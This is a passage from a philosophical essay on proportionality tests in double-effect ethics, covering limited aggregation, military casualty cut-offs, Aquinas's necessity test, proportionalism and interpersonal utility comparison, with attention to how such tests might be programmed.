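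Kirsten Mann answered Tomlin in *The relevance view* (2021) by defending the practice of comparing claims only with those on the opposite side. Mann extends this defence in a doctoral thesis, *The Relevance View* (2026), but concedes that Voorhoeve's version needs more than a repair. Mann argues that, to give plausible guidance with three or more options, the view must treat a claim as providing a reason for one option over another, not a reason for an option on its own. In *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, Hart finds a further difficulty when the larger claims are equal. If an agent can either save one dying person or save another and also cure someone's sore throat, Kamm thinks the sore throat shouldn't determine who lives. Hart argues that neither of the two main kinds of relevance view can handle such cases without giving up intuitive verdicts in other cases.

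Joe Horton's "fatal dilemma" (2018) concerns what happens when groups merge. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2024) explains it with hospital wards, and the values above reproduce its structure. Suppose ward A has one dying patient and ward B has 1,000 patients who will each lose a finger, so the hospital should help ward A. Then 100 patients who will each lose a leg join ward A, and six join ward B. Some versions of the relevance view match the dying patient with ward B's six legs, which outweigh the death by 120 to 100. They then match ward A's 100 legs with the 1,000 fingers, which outweigh the legs by 3,000 to 2,000. On these versions, the hospital should therefore switch to ward B, although ward A gained many more patients who will lose a leg.

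Hart agrees that this result is devastating, but replies that the view can avoid it by continuing to favour ward A. Two groups that lose separately can then win when they are combined. In separate choices, six legs beat the life and 1,000 fingers beat 100 legs, yet the life and the 100 legs together beat the six legs and the fingers. Hart shows that no relevance view can avoid this kind of reversal, because the winners change when the groups are paired the other way, with the life beating the fingers and the 100 legs beating the six legs.

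Hart argues that such reversals are tolerable because values often fail to add up in everyday life. A football team with the better player in every position can lose to one whose players work well together. This analogy is only partly reassuring, because teammates affect one another's play, while patients on a ward may not affect one another. The reversal is a practical problem for programmers, because a hospital that decides ward by ward can get a different answer than if it decided for the whole building.

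### The relevance view under uncertainty

Most real decisions also involve risk, which makes the cycle harder to tolerate. Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, describes a ship carrying medicine in thick fog. One person will die on island A, 1,000 people will each lose an arm on island B, and a million will each lose a finger on island C. The captain knows that the ship is near one island and can reach a second after a stressful delay, but not which two they are. The possibilities are equally likely:

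| Nearer island | Farther island | The relevance view favours |
|---|---|---|
| A, one death | B, 1,000 arms | The farther island |
| B, 1,000 arms | C, a million fingers | The farther island |
| C, a million fingers | A, one death | The farther island |

Whichever row is true, the captain should sail to the farther island. But every islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whether the captain chooses the nearer or the farther island, and rescue from the farther one comes later. Going to the nearer island therefore gives every islander better prospects, and they would all vote for it.

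A program could favour either answer, depending on when it calculates averages. It chooses the nearer island if it works out each person's expected loss before applying the relevance limit, and the farther one if it applies the limit in each possible situation and then averages the totals. Kowalczyk leaves the choice to defenders of the view. Horton had also argued from risk and repeated decisions, but Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the same conflict arises without risk. Wu replies by rejecting Horton's principles about how choices at different times should fit together.

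In a later manuscript, *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, Wu is less sympathetic to the relevance view. Wu asks how much it matters if an enormous number of people must each wait a few minutes for a show to start, with nobody's life at stake. If it matters enormously, small harms do add up, and our intuition that they can never outweigh a life is unreliable. If it matters little, perhaps even large harms to different people never add up. A defender of the relevance view could say that the importance of the delay depends on the alternative. Wu finds that answer baffling, though it seems close to Mann's account of reasons, on which a claim supports an option only relative to an alternative.

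### Thresholds in military targeting

Military planners already use numerical limits on civilian harm. International humanitarian law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The law gives no margin or ratio, so anyone who automates the rule has to supply one.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots in the late 2000s. It sits between the robot's decision to fire and the weapon, and first checks the proposed attack against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack passes, the governor estimates the civilian harm from different weapons, aiming patterns and firing positions, and looks for a combination that would destroy the target with as little harm as possible. It tolerates more harm when the target's military necessity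 is higher, and withholds fire if every combination would do too much. In simplified form, the rule is

> H ≤ c(N)

where N is the target's military necessity and c is the most civilian harm that the designers allow at that level. People therefore decide in advance how important each kind of target is and how many civilian casualties it could justify. The robot supplies only the estimate of harm.

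Casualty cut-off values are simpler still. United States forces have used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths at which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. According to Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official, the number was 30 at the start of the 2003 Iraq war, and strikes expected to kill that many needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that Israeli orders at the start of the Gaza war allowed officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike.

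A cut-off of this kind depends only on the expected harm, not on the good. Suppose the value is 30. A strike expected to kill 29 civilians to destroy one truck stays below it, while one expected to kill 31 to prevent an attack on thousands goes to a higher authority. This is reasonable if the cut-off only determines who decides, and a commander must still judge whether the smaller strike is proportionate. The cut-off is a poor substitute for that judgement, and critics worry that officers under pressure will treat it as an allowance. A limit on each strike also doesn't limit the total deaths in a campaign, since 100 strikes that each kill 20 civilians kill 2,000.

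Legal critics of automation object to fixing the exchange rate between good and bad effects beforehand. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that proportionality requires human judgement in context, and that designers could not program for every situation in advance. The military advantage of destroying a bridge, for example, can disappear overnight if the enemy retreats, so a necessity score from the previous day would permit too much harm. Arkin replies to critics of armed robots that the robots need only behave better than human soldiers, who may act out of fear or anger.

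The political philosopher Michael Walzer's work on war suggests a different ethical objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walzer argues that those who foresee causing harm must accept extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it. A strike expected to kill ten civilians could be well below a cut-off of 30 and still be wrong if waiting until nightfall would spare them all. Arkin's governor partly meets this demand by searching for a less harmful attack, but a search limited to weapons and firing positions would leave out the option of soldiers taking more risk themselves.

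Supporters of fixed numbers can reply that unaided judgement is inconsistent, since military experts vary widely in how many civilian deaths they would accept for the same target. A number at least lets a superior or a court check whether an officer exceeded it.

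## The view that a proportionate reason is not a comparison of totals

Someone who judges that a commander should delay a strike until nightfall if this would spare civilians is comparing two ways of carrying out the same strike. They don't have to decide how many deaths the target is worth. The earliest account of proportion in the double-effect tradition relies on much the same kind of comparison.

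### Using no more force than the end requires

Aquinas argued in the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* (second part of the second part, question 64, article 7) that a defender may kill without intending to. He added that even a well-meant act becomes unlawful if it is "out of proportion to the end", as when a defender uses "more than necessary violence".

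Here Aquinas compares the act with its end, rather than the attacker's death with the defender's survival. He adds that nobody has to give up moderate self-defence to spare an attacker, because people have a greater duty to care for their own lives than for other people's. That reason doesn't depend on how many attackers there are. Suppose three men attack a woman on a cliff path, and the only push that will save her also sends all three over the edge. If every life counts as 1, the total is 1 − 3 = −2 and the push fails a net-utility test. It passes Aquinas's test because she used no more force than she needed. A modeller could get the same verdict from a sum by giving attackers' lives a lower utility.

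Aquinas's requirement is a necessity test, which an act passes if no less harmful way of reaching the same end is available. It is still Catholic teaching, and the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* repeats it in his words. An act passes a balance test if the good outweighs the harm, and it can pass either test and fail the other. The guard who shot a man to protect five people, when locking a door would have stopped him, passes a balance test but fails the necessity test. The power company that electrocutes a worker to spare its customers a minute's blackout passes the necessity test if it has no other way to keep the power on. So the proportionality condition must include something besides necessity to rule out ends that are too trivial.

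Some modern statements of double effect require agents to avoid the bad effect if they can attain the good one without it, and separately require the good to compensate for the bad. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is one example. Most of the programs that sum utilities kept only the second requirement, so they can permit harm that the agent could easily avoid.

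Cataldo (2022), in *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*, reads Aquinas's limit as a check on intention. Using far more force than the situation requires is evidence that the defender wanted the attacker dead. This evidence can mislead, because a terrified defender may hit too hard while wanting only to escape, and one who hates the attacker may use exactly the force required. A program that already has the agent's goals as an input would gain little from this check, but it could still separately require that the force be necessary.

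### Goods that have no common measure

The philosophers Germain Grisez, John Finnis and Joseph Boyle accept that people may sometimes cause harm as a side effect, but deny that anyone can justify it by weighing the harm against the good. In *Difficult Moral Questions* (1997), Grisez lists eight kinds of basic good, which people can seek for their own sake:

- life and health
- knowledge and the experience of beauty
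- skilled work and play
- harmony with other people
- inner peace
- consistency between judgement, choice and action
- friendship with God
- marriage

Grisez argues that nobody can measure and compare the goods at stake in two options. For example, when considering whether to kill a terminally ill patient to end their suffering, we can compare how we feel about the patient living in pain for several more weeks or being dead in a few minutes. But Grisez denies that we can measure the goods involved by these feelings, or that reason can establish which outcome would be better for the people concerned.

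This view goes further than the case for ordinal tests, which rank goods without measuring the distances between them. Grisez grants in *Christian Moral Principles* that goods form hierarchies in several senses, but argues that none of these hierarchies supplies the common denominator that weighing would need.

Boyle, Grisez and Finnis (1990), in *Incoherence and Consequentialism (or Proportionalism)*, argue that "choose the option with more good" cannot guide a morally significant choice. Suppose one option offers everything the other does and something extra. Then there is no reason to choose the other, and nothing to deliberate about. If each option has an attraction the other lacks, there is a real choice, but neither option simply contains more good.

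This argument seems to imply that too many options are incomparable. Leaving a swimmer to drown has one attraction that a rescue lacks, because it keeps one's coat dry, yet hardly anyone would call the two options incomparable. Theologians on the other side of the debate similarly observe that people judge a human being to be more valuable than a stone. Grisez could reply that a dry coat is only a means to other goods, but the same difficulty arises with two basic goods, as in a choice between saving a child and saving a painting from a burning museum. Grisez would have to appeal to fairness to explain why we should save the child, because he cannot say that life outweighs beauty.

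### How fairness judges a side effect

Grisez holds in *Christian Moral Principles* that accepting a side effect needs no reason beyond the goodness of what the agent is acting for. Other duties can still forbid the act, though this view seems to drop Mangan's demand for a grave reason. The main one is fairness, which Grisez applies through the Golden Rule by asking agents to put themselves in the place of the people they affect. In the museum case, nobody in the child's place would think it fair to burn for a painting. Agents must also keep their commitments, such as those to a family or a profession.

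Grisez applies the Golden Rule, with its imagined trading of places, only to acts that break no other moral norm. Someone who would rather hear a kind lie than a painful truth can't use the rule to justify lying, because Grisez thinks lying is already wrong.

Finnis, Grisez and Boyle (2001) illustrate this for risk with an example in *"Direct" and "Indirect"*. A man at a party can sleep on an uncomfortable sofa, pay for a taxi or drive home while unfit to drive. He drives, to save money, and runs someone down. The injury is a side effect, but he is responsible for it because he should have chosen one of the other options. If his hostess had suffered a heart attack and he had taken the same risk to get her to hospital, driving might well have been reasonable.

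The risk to pedestrians is the same in both stories and only the reason for taking it differs, so the driver seems to be weighing a life against a taxi fare. A defender of the fairness view can answer that the driver is checking for consistency. He would accept other people driving in that state to save a life, perhaps his own, but not to save a fare. Yet he can't say which risks he would accept without comparing what is at stake for him. The view therefore still involves a comparison, though now of what a reasonable person would put up with rather than of the goods themselves. If someone's answers about which risks they would accept were complete and consistent enough, a programmer could work out utilities from them. A defender therefore has to hold that the answers have gaps, so that in some cases a reasonable person could either accept or refuse the risk.

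An act can satisfy the means condition and still be unfair. Suppose a pregnant woman has a slow-growing cancer of the uterus, and waiting a few weeks would save her baby without much greater risk to her. Finnis and colleagues argue that removing the uterus at once would not be intentional killing, because the baby's death would be a side effect, but that it would still be seriously unjust to the baby.

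They apply the same approach to a now largely historical operation in which a surgeon crushes the skull of a baby stuck in the birth canal, because otherwise both mother and baby will die. They argue, against many other Catholic moralists, that the surgeon need not intend the baby's death, and that the decision should then depend on fairness to both. They don't settle whether the operation is fair, but they note that the baby is expected to die whatever anyone does. This makes the case easier than most, since the baby loses little by the operation. They also concede that the moral evaluation of side effects is "not yet sufficiently studied in Catholic moral theology".

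### One death against five

The switch case is harder for the fairness view because the person on the side track will live if the bystander does nothing. Under the Golden Rule, a bystander who imagines being that person would want the trolley left alone, but one who imagines being any of the five would want it diverted. Settling this conflict by counting the positions would reintroduce the comparison of totals that the view rejects.

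One way to continue is to imagine being one of the six without knowing which. If the trolley stays on course, each person has a one-in-six chance of being the survivor. If the bystander diverts it, each has a five-in-six chance of surviving. All six would therefore choose diversion, without having to measure life against any other good. But when every stake is a life, this method always favours saving the larger number, just as adding up the lives does. With 1,001 people on the trolley's current track and 1,000 on the other, diverting raises each person's chance of survival from about 49.98% to 50.02%, so the method still favours diverting. It also permits pushing the large man if he counts as one of the six, so the means condition would still have to forbid that.

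A coin toss would be impartial too. It would give each of the six an even chance of surviving, and on average three would survive instead of five. Fairness rules out favouring the one because he is a friend, but it doesn't determine which of the two procedures to use.

Fairness is more helpful when the case includes facts that a total leaves out. Suppose the railway has promised the man on the side track that no trolley will use it while he works there, and the five have climbed a fence and ignored a warning. Or suppose the bystander is the signalman, whose job is to keep trolleys off occupied tracks. Promises, warnings and jobs can affect what each person may fairly expect, even though the number of deaths stays the same. The standard trolley case leaves out such details, which may be why fairness is so little help there.

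Defenders of the fairness view could also deny that the doctrine has to permit diverting the trolley. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Elizabeth Anscombe among those who hold an absolutist version of double effect and deny that it permits diversion. Thomson, who had earlier defended diversion, argued in 2008 that it would be wrong for a bystander. A programmer can't assume that every version of the doctrine must reach the verdict that five outweigh one. But a program must either divert the trolley or leave it on course, and if fairness gives no answer, who dies depends on the default the designer chose.

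### When proportion absorbs the other conditions

Other Catholic moralists instead made proportionate reason the centre of moral judgement. The debate began with a 1965 article on double effect by Peter Knauer, a German Jesuit. Knauer argued that causing or permitting a harm is morally wrong only if the agent lacks a proportionate reason, and that a harm counts as "direct" in the moral sense only when that reason is missing. He judged proportion by whether an act undermines, in the long run, the value it aims at, not by a simple total. For example, a student who studies so hard that exhaustion prevents any learning lacks a proportionate reason.

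The theory that grew out of this debate became known as proportionalism. Its best-known American defender, Richard McCormick, set three requirements for a proportionate reason. The value at stake must be at least equal to the value sacrificed, there must be no less harmful way of protecting it here and now, and protecting it in this way must not undermine it in the long run. The first is a balance test and the second is a necessity test. Later versions can come closer to comparing totals. For example, Hallett's *Greater Good* defends proportionalism with a norm called Value Maximization.

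Proportionalism changes each of the doctrine's other three conditions:

- The first condition forbids acts that are wrong in themselves. Proportionalists deny that anyone can identify such acts by describing what the agent does and leaving out the reasons for it.
- The second forbids intending the harm. On Knauer's account, whether a harm is direct depends on whether there is a proportionate reason, so this condition no longer adds a separate test.
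- The third forbids using harm as a means, but a proportionate reason can now justify doing so.

Only the proportionality condition can then make an act wrong. If a program computes that condition as a sum, it can no longer distinguish pushing the large man from diverting the trolley. McCormick's third requirement could still separate them if a practice of using people's bodies to stop trolleys would weaken respect for life in general. But the distinction would then depend on a prediction about society, and the fact that the man's death is a means would no longer matter in itself.

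The theory became popular partly because the traditional rules could give strange results. Suppose soldiers come looking for a wounded friend hiding in your house. Traditional teaching forbids lying to them, but if they attack your friend, it permits whatever force is necessary, even if all of them die. Proportionalists argue that a lie would be the lesser evil. They would also let Juno turn on the lights in the burning house.

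Pope John Paul II rejected proportionalism in his 1993 encyclical *Veritatis Splendor*. He accepted that responsible people must consider consequences, but denied that consequences alone determine whether an act is right. He held that some kinds of act are wrong because of what the agent chooses to do, whatever the further aim, and condemned the thesis that we must consider all of an act's foreseeable consequences before classifying it as wrong. Some proportionalists replied that he had misunderstood their position.

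He also raised two objections to the arithmetic. First, nobody can work out all the good and bad effects of an act. Better forecasting could reduce this problem, which affects every test that considers consequences, including a search for less harmful alternatives. Second, the criteria for measuring the effects "remain obscure". Forecasting can't solve this, because even a program that could predict every effect would need someone to supply the utilities.

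The encyclical rejects the idea that proportion can override the other conditions, but it leaves the proportionality condition itself in place. Cataldo cites the older principle that an act is good only if it is good in every respect, so a single defect makes it bad. A program that follows this principle must test the four conditions separately and require an act to pass all of them. If it instead added up scores for the conditions, a large enough benefit could make up for using someone as a means, and the program would become proportionalist without its designer noticing.

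### Five dimensions of proportion

The summing formulas leave out most of the five factors that Cataldo lists. These factors come from older Catholic textbooks, such as a manual by John McHugh and Charles Callan. The last factor is the obligation to prevent the bad effect, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy misquotes it as an obligation to prevent the bad "act". The contrasts in the table are hypothetical.

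| Dimension | Example of a contrast | Does a plain utility sum include it? |
|---|---|---|
| How bad the effect is | A death or a bruise | Yes |
| How far the effect depends on the act | A flood that only this act would cause, or one that was likely anyway | No, or only as a yes or no |
| How close the effect is to the act | A death during surgery, or one from an infection weeks later | No |
| How certain the effect is | A certain death, or a one-in-ten risk | No, unless the program multiplies by probability |
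| How strong the obligation to prevent it is | A drowning that a lifeguard ignores, or one that a passer-by ignores | No |

Dependence is harder to include in a sum than certainty because it comes in degrees. Grisez describes a taxi driver whose work supports a large family and who must legally take passengers wherever they ask, even to places where they will do something the driver thinks wrong. The driver contributes to what the passengers do, but the passengers make their own choices and could have taken another taxi. A program that attributes either all or none of the harm to the driver doesn't represent this partial dependence.

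It is less clear that closeness deserves its own weight. Distant effects are often less certain and depend more on other people's choices, so a program that also discounted them for distance could count those factors twice. A modeller could also make a harm look more distant by splitting one causal step into several.

Obligation is the dimension least like anything in a utility function. Finnis and colleagues describe a hospital doctor who must give a patient a drug by midnight to save her life, but leaves instead to complete a very profitable business deal. They call this manslaughter by gross negligence, and add that it may be a graver sin than a shopkeeper's deliberate killing of a mobster who is extorting money from her. A visitor who knew nothing about the drug could leave at the same moment without doing wrong. A program could triple the weight of a harm that the agent has a duty to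 prevent, but choosing that multiplier would be a moral judgement that the list doesn't supply.

Cataldo gives no formula for combining the five. He calls the good effect of removing a cancerous uterus during pregnancy proportionate because the mother's life is the only one that anyone can save, and because the procedure preserves both lives as far as possible. The first reason concerns what would happen without the procedure, and the second is close to a necessity test. Neither requires comparing the value of the mother's life with that of the fetus's life.

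### What a programmer could build

The necessity test is the easiest part of this view to program. The program would search for a less harmful way to the same good:

1. It records the good that the proposed plan achieves and the harm it causes.
2. It looks for other plans that the agent could carry out from the same starting point.
3. It discards any plan that doesn't achieve the good or that breaks another condition of double effect.
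4. It rejects the proposed plan if one of the remaining plans does less harm.

The last step compares harms only with other harms, so the program doesn't have to put deaths and electricity bills on a common scale. It still needs a way to determine which of two harms is worse, and a model that includes the alternatives. For example, it can't recommend locking the door if the model doesn't include that among the guard's possible acts.

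A necessity test probably takes more computation than a net-utility test, because it has to consider alternative plans, while a net-utility test needs the outcome of only one plan, or two with a baseline. An agent with three possible acts at each of 10 steps has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans, and with 20 steps it has about 3.5 billion. Lindner and colleagues do not state a theorem about the difficulty of the necessity test, so this comparison is an inference, but an argument like their proof for utilitarianism supports it. Any planning puzzle with harmless steps can be given a shortcut that reaches the goal immediately but injures someone. The shortcut passes the necessity test only if the original puzzle has no solution, so running the test is at least as hard as finding out whether the puzzle can be solved.

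Small cases would still take little computation, and the program can reject a plan quickly because it needs to find only one less harmful alternative. Approving a plan takes longer because the program has to rule out every alternative. A designer could set a time limit and let the program approve a plan if it has found no less harmful alternative by then. Aquinas offers some support for this in the article after the one on self-defence, where he holds that someone who causes a death by chance is not guilty of it if they were doing something lawful and took due care. A time limit would define due care for a machine, although someone would have to decide how long it should be.

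A strict search would also miss some of the best alternatives. In the case of the slow-growing cancer, waiting saves the baby but slightly increases the risk to the mother. The program would discard this option at step 3 because it doesn't achieve quite the same good as operating now. To keep it, the designer has to specify how much extra risk to the mother is acceptable for the sake of the baby, which brings back a comparison between one person's good and another's harm.

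Another approach is to list defeating conditions, any one of which withdraws permission. An essay in Public Discourse states double effect in roughly this form, requiring that the agent not have been negligent, that there be no other way to address the problem, and that the goods at stake be great and gravely threatened. A designer could add that the agent must not break a promise or neglect a professional duty. Such a list would rule out the man's driving home to save a taxi fare, because he had another way to get home, and the doctor's leaving for a business deal, because she has a duty to her patient. It would also rule out the power company's action if the designer decides that a minute of electricity is not a great good.

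Checking the list takes little time once someone has supplied the facts, except for the condition about other ways, which needs the search. The difficulty is that a program needs a rule for applying words such as "great" and "gravely", and a designer who writes one has either ranked the goods or set a threshold. The list is also inadequate for the switch case. If diverting the trolley is the only way to save the five and no promise or duty forbids it, the program permits the act, but it would also permit killing five people to save one, since one life is a great good and gravely threatened.

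A program could refer cases like that to a person. Referral suits Grisez's view well, because his method relies on imagining other people's positions and learning from morally admirable people, and neither is easy to write as a list of facts. The program could describe the harms, the alternatives it has found and the duties involved, without adding them up. In an emergency, the answer may come too late. If the program does nothing while it waits, the five people on the main track die, so the designer still has to choose what it does in the meantime.

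## Can a test avoid comparing one person's loss with another's gain?

If a program lists harms and benefits without adding them up, whoever reads the list still has to decide whether one person's loss outweighs another's gain. The rival tests differ in how much of this comparison they require. A few try to avoid interpersonal comparison altogether. Some require only the judgement that Ann's loss is greater than Ben's gain, and others require an estimate of how many times greater it is.

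Economists have studied which of these comparisons a collective decision requires. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory in 1951, held that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework so that theorists could assume some comparisons are meaningful and see which rules that allows.

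### Rescaling one person's utilities

A length is the same in centimetres and in inches, although the numbers differ. Sen applied this idea to utilities, requiring a rule to give the same verdict on any two sets of numbers that carry the same information about people's welfare. A designer can therefore check whether a test relies on an interpersonal comparison by changing one person's scale, leaving everyone else's alone and seeing whether the verdict changes.

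Suppose an act costs A 4 units of utility, gives B 3 and gives C 2. The sum is

> −4 + 3 + 2 = +1

and the act passes a net-utility test that requires a total above zero. Now double every number on A's scale. A still prefers the same things, in the same order and by the same proportions, so if people share no common unit, the new scale is as legitimate as the old one. But the sum becomes

> −8 + 3 + 2 = −3

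and the act fails, although nothing has happened to A, B or C. The first verdict depended on the assumption that one of A's units is worth the same as one of B's or C's. A ratio test depends on it too, since the ratio of good to harm falls from 1.25 to 0.625. So does the relevance view, which has to determine whether one person's claim is, say, a tenth as strong as another's.

An ordinal test uses only the order of the three sizes. The act fails EachForOne, the rule that every harm must be proportional to at least one good, because A's loss is larger than either gain. It still fails if A's scale is doubled, but it passes if the scale is halved, because A's loss is then 2, which both gains match or exceed. Ordinal tests therefore also rely on interpersonal comparisons.

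Ordinal tests rely on weaker comparisons between people than sums do. Suppose the designer squares all three sizes, so the loss of 4 becomes 16 and the gains of 3 and 2 become 9 and 4. Their order is the same, so an ordinal test gives the same verdict, but the sum falls from +1 to 9 + 4 − 16 = −3. A designer who uses an ordinal test has to defend the order of losses and gains across people, but not the distances between them.

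Even to tell whether one person's loss is larger than another's gain, a test needs more than a ranking of how well off people are. Suppose A falls from 100 to 64 and B rises from 1 to 16, so A's loss of 36 is larger than B's gain of 15. If we take the square root of every level, A falls from 10 to 8 and B rises from 1 to 4. The ranking is unchanged, but B's gain of 3 is now larger than A's loss of 2.

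A designer who can only rank people by how well off they are could still use leximin. This rule favours the option whose worst-off person does best and breaks ties by the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. If all deaths rank equally, leximin favours diverting the trolley in the switch case, because somebody dies either way but the second worst-off person lives only if the bystander diverts it. The rule is also extreme, since it would let a thousand people each lose a leg to spare one person a bruise, provided they all remained better off than that person.

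### Tests that survive any rescaling

The Pareto rule forbids any act that leaves someone worse off, so it forbids the example act because A loses. No legitimate rescaling changes this, because none turns a loss into a gain. But the rule would also forbid rescuing a thousand people if one bystander were scratched. HERA's Pareto-inspired principle avoids this, but it usually permits every option when each harms a different person. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) describes the general problem that, without any interpersonal comparisons, all Pareto-efficient outcomes count as equally desirable. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody could gain without someone else losing.

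A program could instead count the people who gain and the people who lose. B and C outnumber A, so the act passes however anyone rescales the utilities. This test decides every case except ties. But a test can avoid comparing the sizes of losses and gains only by ignoring those sizes, so this one would also let the power company electrocute its worker if two customers each gained a minute of electricity.

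Majority counting also breaks down when there are more than two options, because majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Arrow proved that this is not a quirk of voting. With three or more options, no method that uses only people's individual rankings can meet all of these requirements:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a complete and consistent order.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the method.
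- Its comparison of two options doesn't depend on how people rank a third.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Measuring each person's welfare more finely doesn't avoid the comparison. Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when numerical utilities replace rankings, unless those utilities can be compared between people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains.

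Setting each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1 before adding cancels any rescaling. But when the only options are acting and doing nothing, everyone with a preference has exactly one point at stake, so the worker's death counts the same as a customer's minute of light, and the method is majority counting again. With a third option, the weight of that minute depends on how the customer would fare under an alternative that perhaps nobody intends to choose, which breaks the fourth requirement. The method can also be unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a person who is content with cheap food with one whom only caviar satisfies, and questions whether we should treat them as equally well off when each gets what they want. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, Baccelli (2022) defends a revised version of the claim that escaping Arrow's result requires interpersonal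 comparisons, while accepting that the claim is false when understood narrowly.

### What each test needs

The table applies the main tests to the act in which A loses 4, B gains 3 and C gains 2. "Stretching" means any change to the numbers that keeps their order and doesn't turn a gain into a loss.

| Test | What it needs | Changes that never affect its verdict | Verdict on the act |
|---|---|---|---|
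| Pareto rule | No comparison between people | Stretching each person's scale differently | Fails, because A loses |
| Counting gainers and losers | No comparison of size | Stretching each person's scale differently | Passes, by two to one |
| Ordinal tests | An order of losses and gains across people | Stretching all losses and gains in the same way | Fails EachForOne; undecided if each harm needs a different good |
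| Sum above zero, or minimum ratio | A common unit | Multiplying everyone's losses and gains by the same number | Passes the sum; passes a ratio test if the required ratio is 1.25 or less |
| Counting lives | The assumption that lives are equal | Any change to utilities | No verdict, because nobody's life is at stake |

A test with a fixed margin requires slightly more than one that only sums utilities, because the margin must be on the same scale as the utilities. If the required margin is 1.5, an act with a surplus of 1 fails, but it passes if the designer doubles everyone's utilities without doubling the margin.

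A test that uses only ordinal grades can still depend on comparing one person's loss with another's. Suppose a program asks the people affected to grade their own losses as minor, serious or grave. Some people may grade more strictly than others, and if there is no limit on how much their thresholds differ, the grades carry no more information than each person's own ranking. A result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem then applies. The designer could instead assign one grade to each kind of injury, but would then be making the interpersonal comparison in advance, by counting a broken finger the same for a pianist as for a singer. Programs that assign utilities to facts, such as "this leg is broken", also have this comparison built in.

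Rescaling people's utilities doesn't change a count of lives, because whether someone is alive doesn't depend on a utility scale. But counting lives requires a moral premise. Bonnemains and colleagues state that they treat all human lives as equal, which they call a "simplifying assumption". In a note, they describe it as a strong assumption, made to avoid the ethical problems of comparing the value of lives. They also criticize the Moral Machine, a website about whom a self-driving car should hit, for sorting people into categories such as young and old or law-abiding and not. But they concede that their preference for saving the five over the large man might change if they knew more about these people. A program that scores every death at −1 also assumes that lives are equal, even if its designer doesn't say so.

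### Harsanyi's defence of a common unit

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding people's utilities. He assumed that each member of a group, and whoever decides for the group, has preferences among risky prospects that follow expected utility theory. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. He proved that the group's preferences must then match a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

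This theorem supports adding but doesn't supply the weights, so the designer still has to decide how much a unit on each person's scale is worth. If A, B and C each have a weight of 1, the example act scores −4 + 3 + 2 = +1. If we double A's scale and halve A's weight, the score is still −8 × ½ + 3 + 2 = +1, but if we double the scale and keep the weight at 1, the score is −3.

Harsanyi thought we could compare one person's loss with another's gain by imagining ourselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes and upbringing as well as their circumstances. People react differently to the same loss, but he held that the same psychological laws explain all their reactions, so a comparison between them can be right or wrong. We do make such comparisons, as when a parent decides which of two hurt children needs a doctor first. It's less clear how two careful observers who disagreed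 could find out which of them was right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that interpersonal comparisons are harder to justify if welfare is a feeling that people can experience only from the inside than if it consists of objective goods. A program that assigns utilities to deaths and broken legs is closer to the objective view, which makes a common unit easier to defend. But such a program can't account for how much a particular person minds the injury.

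The comparison also need not be exact. Pivato models approximate comparisons and finds that even very weak assumptions can narrow the choice to a fairly small set of outcomes. In a simple version, one of A's units is worth w of the others' units. The act passes if 5 − 4w is above zero, so w must be below 1.25. A designer who is confident only that w lies between 0.5 and 1.2 can let the act pass. If w might be as high as 2, the program should leave the case undecided. If A lost 12 units instead of 4, the act would fail across both ranges, because even w = 0.5 gives 5 − 12 × 0.5 = −1.

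### Taurek's case against adding losses

A common unit would let a test add different people's losses and gains, but it would not establish that adding them is right. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, borrows a case from Foot's paper on double effect. Six people will die without a drug. One, whom Taurek calls David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek denies that the drug's owner must save the five. If Taurek had no special attachment to anyone involved, he would flip a coin, even if it were fifty against one.

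Taurek's main argument is that anyone who calls the five deaths worse has to explain for whom they are worse. David's death is worse for David, and each of the other deaths is worse for the person who dies, but nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. If six equally valuable objects were in a fire, Taurek would save five rather than one, because the five together are worth more to him. But he cares about people's losses because of what they mean to the people who suffer them, so he sees no total to calculate across people.

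Taurek also argues that if David owned the drug, he could take it himself without wronging the five. He concludes that anyone else who owned it, and had no special obligations, could likewise give it to David.

Taurek rejects aggregating different people's losses, but he would still compare one person's pain with any other single person's, and he accepts that one can be greater. If each death and each rescue is a separate fact, EachForOne is the proportionality test closest to his view, because he defends the indifference to numbers that seemed to be a defect in it. But his case is about whom to help, whereas a program that diverts a trolley kills someone. Taurek himself says that the five would be murderers if they attacked David and took his drug.

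Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that David may favour his own life because it is his own, and that this permission doesn't extend to a stranger who loses nothing either way. Taurek's principle also has a consequence that he accepts but few other people would. Since someone may keep their own arm rather than save a stranger's life, a bystander who could save either the arm or the life without losing anything would not have to save the life.

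Parfit also defends the idea that suffering can be summed. Fifty headaches in one person's life involve more suffering than one headache, even though the person never feels all fifty at once. If headaches don't have to occur at the same time to add up, Parfit sees no reason why they have to occur in the same person. A defender of Taurek could answer that someone who has fifty headaches can judge whether they are worse than a migraine, whereas nobody experiences all the headaches of fifty people. That explains why the comparison is harder across lives, but it doesn't show that fifty people with a headache each suffer no more pain in total than one person with one headache.

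### Whether equal lives require counting

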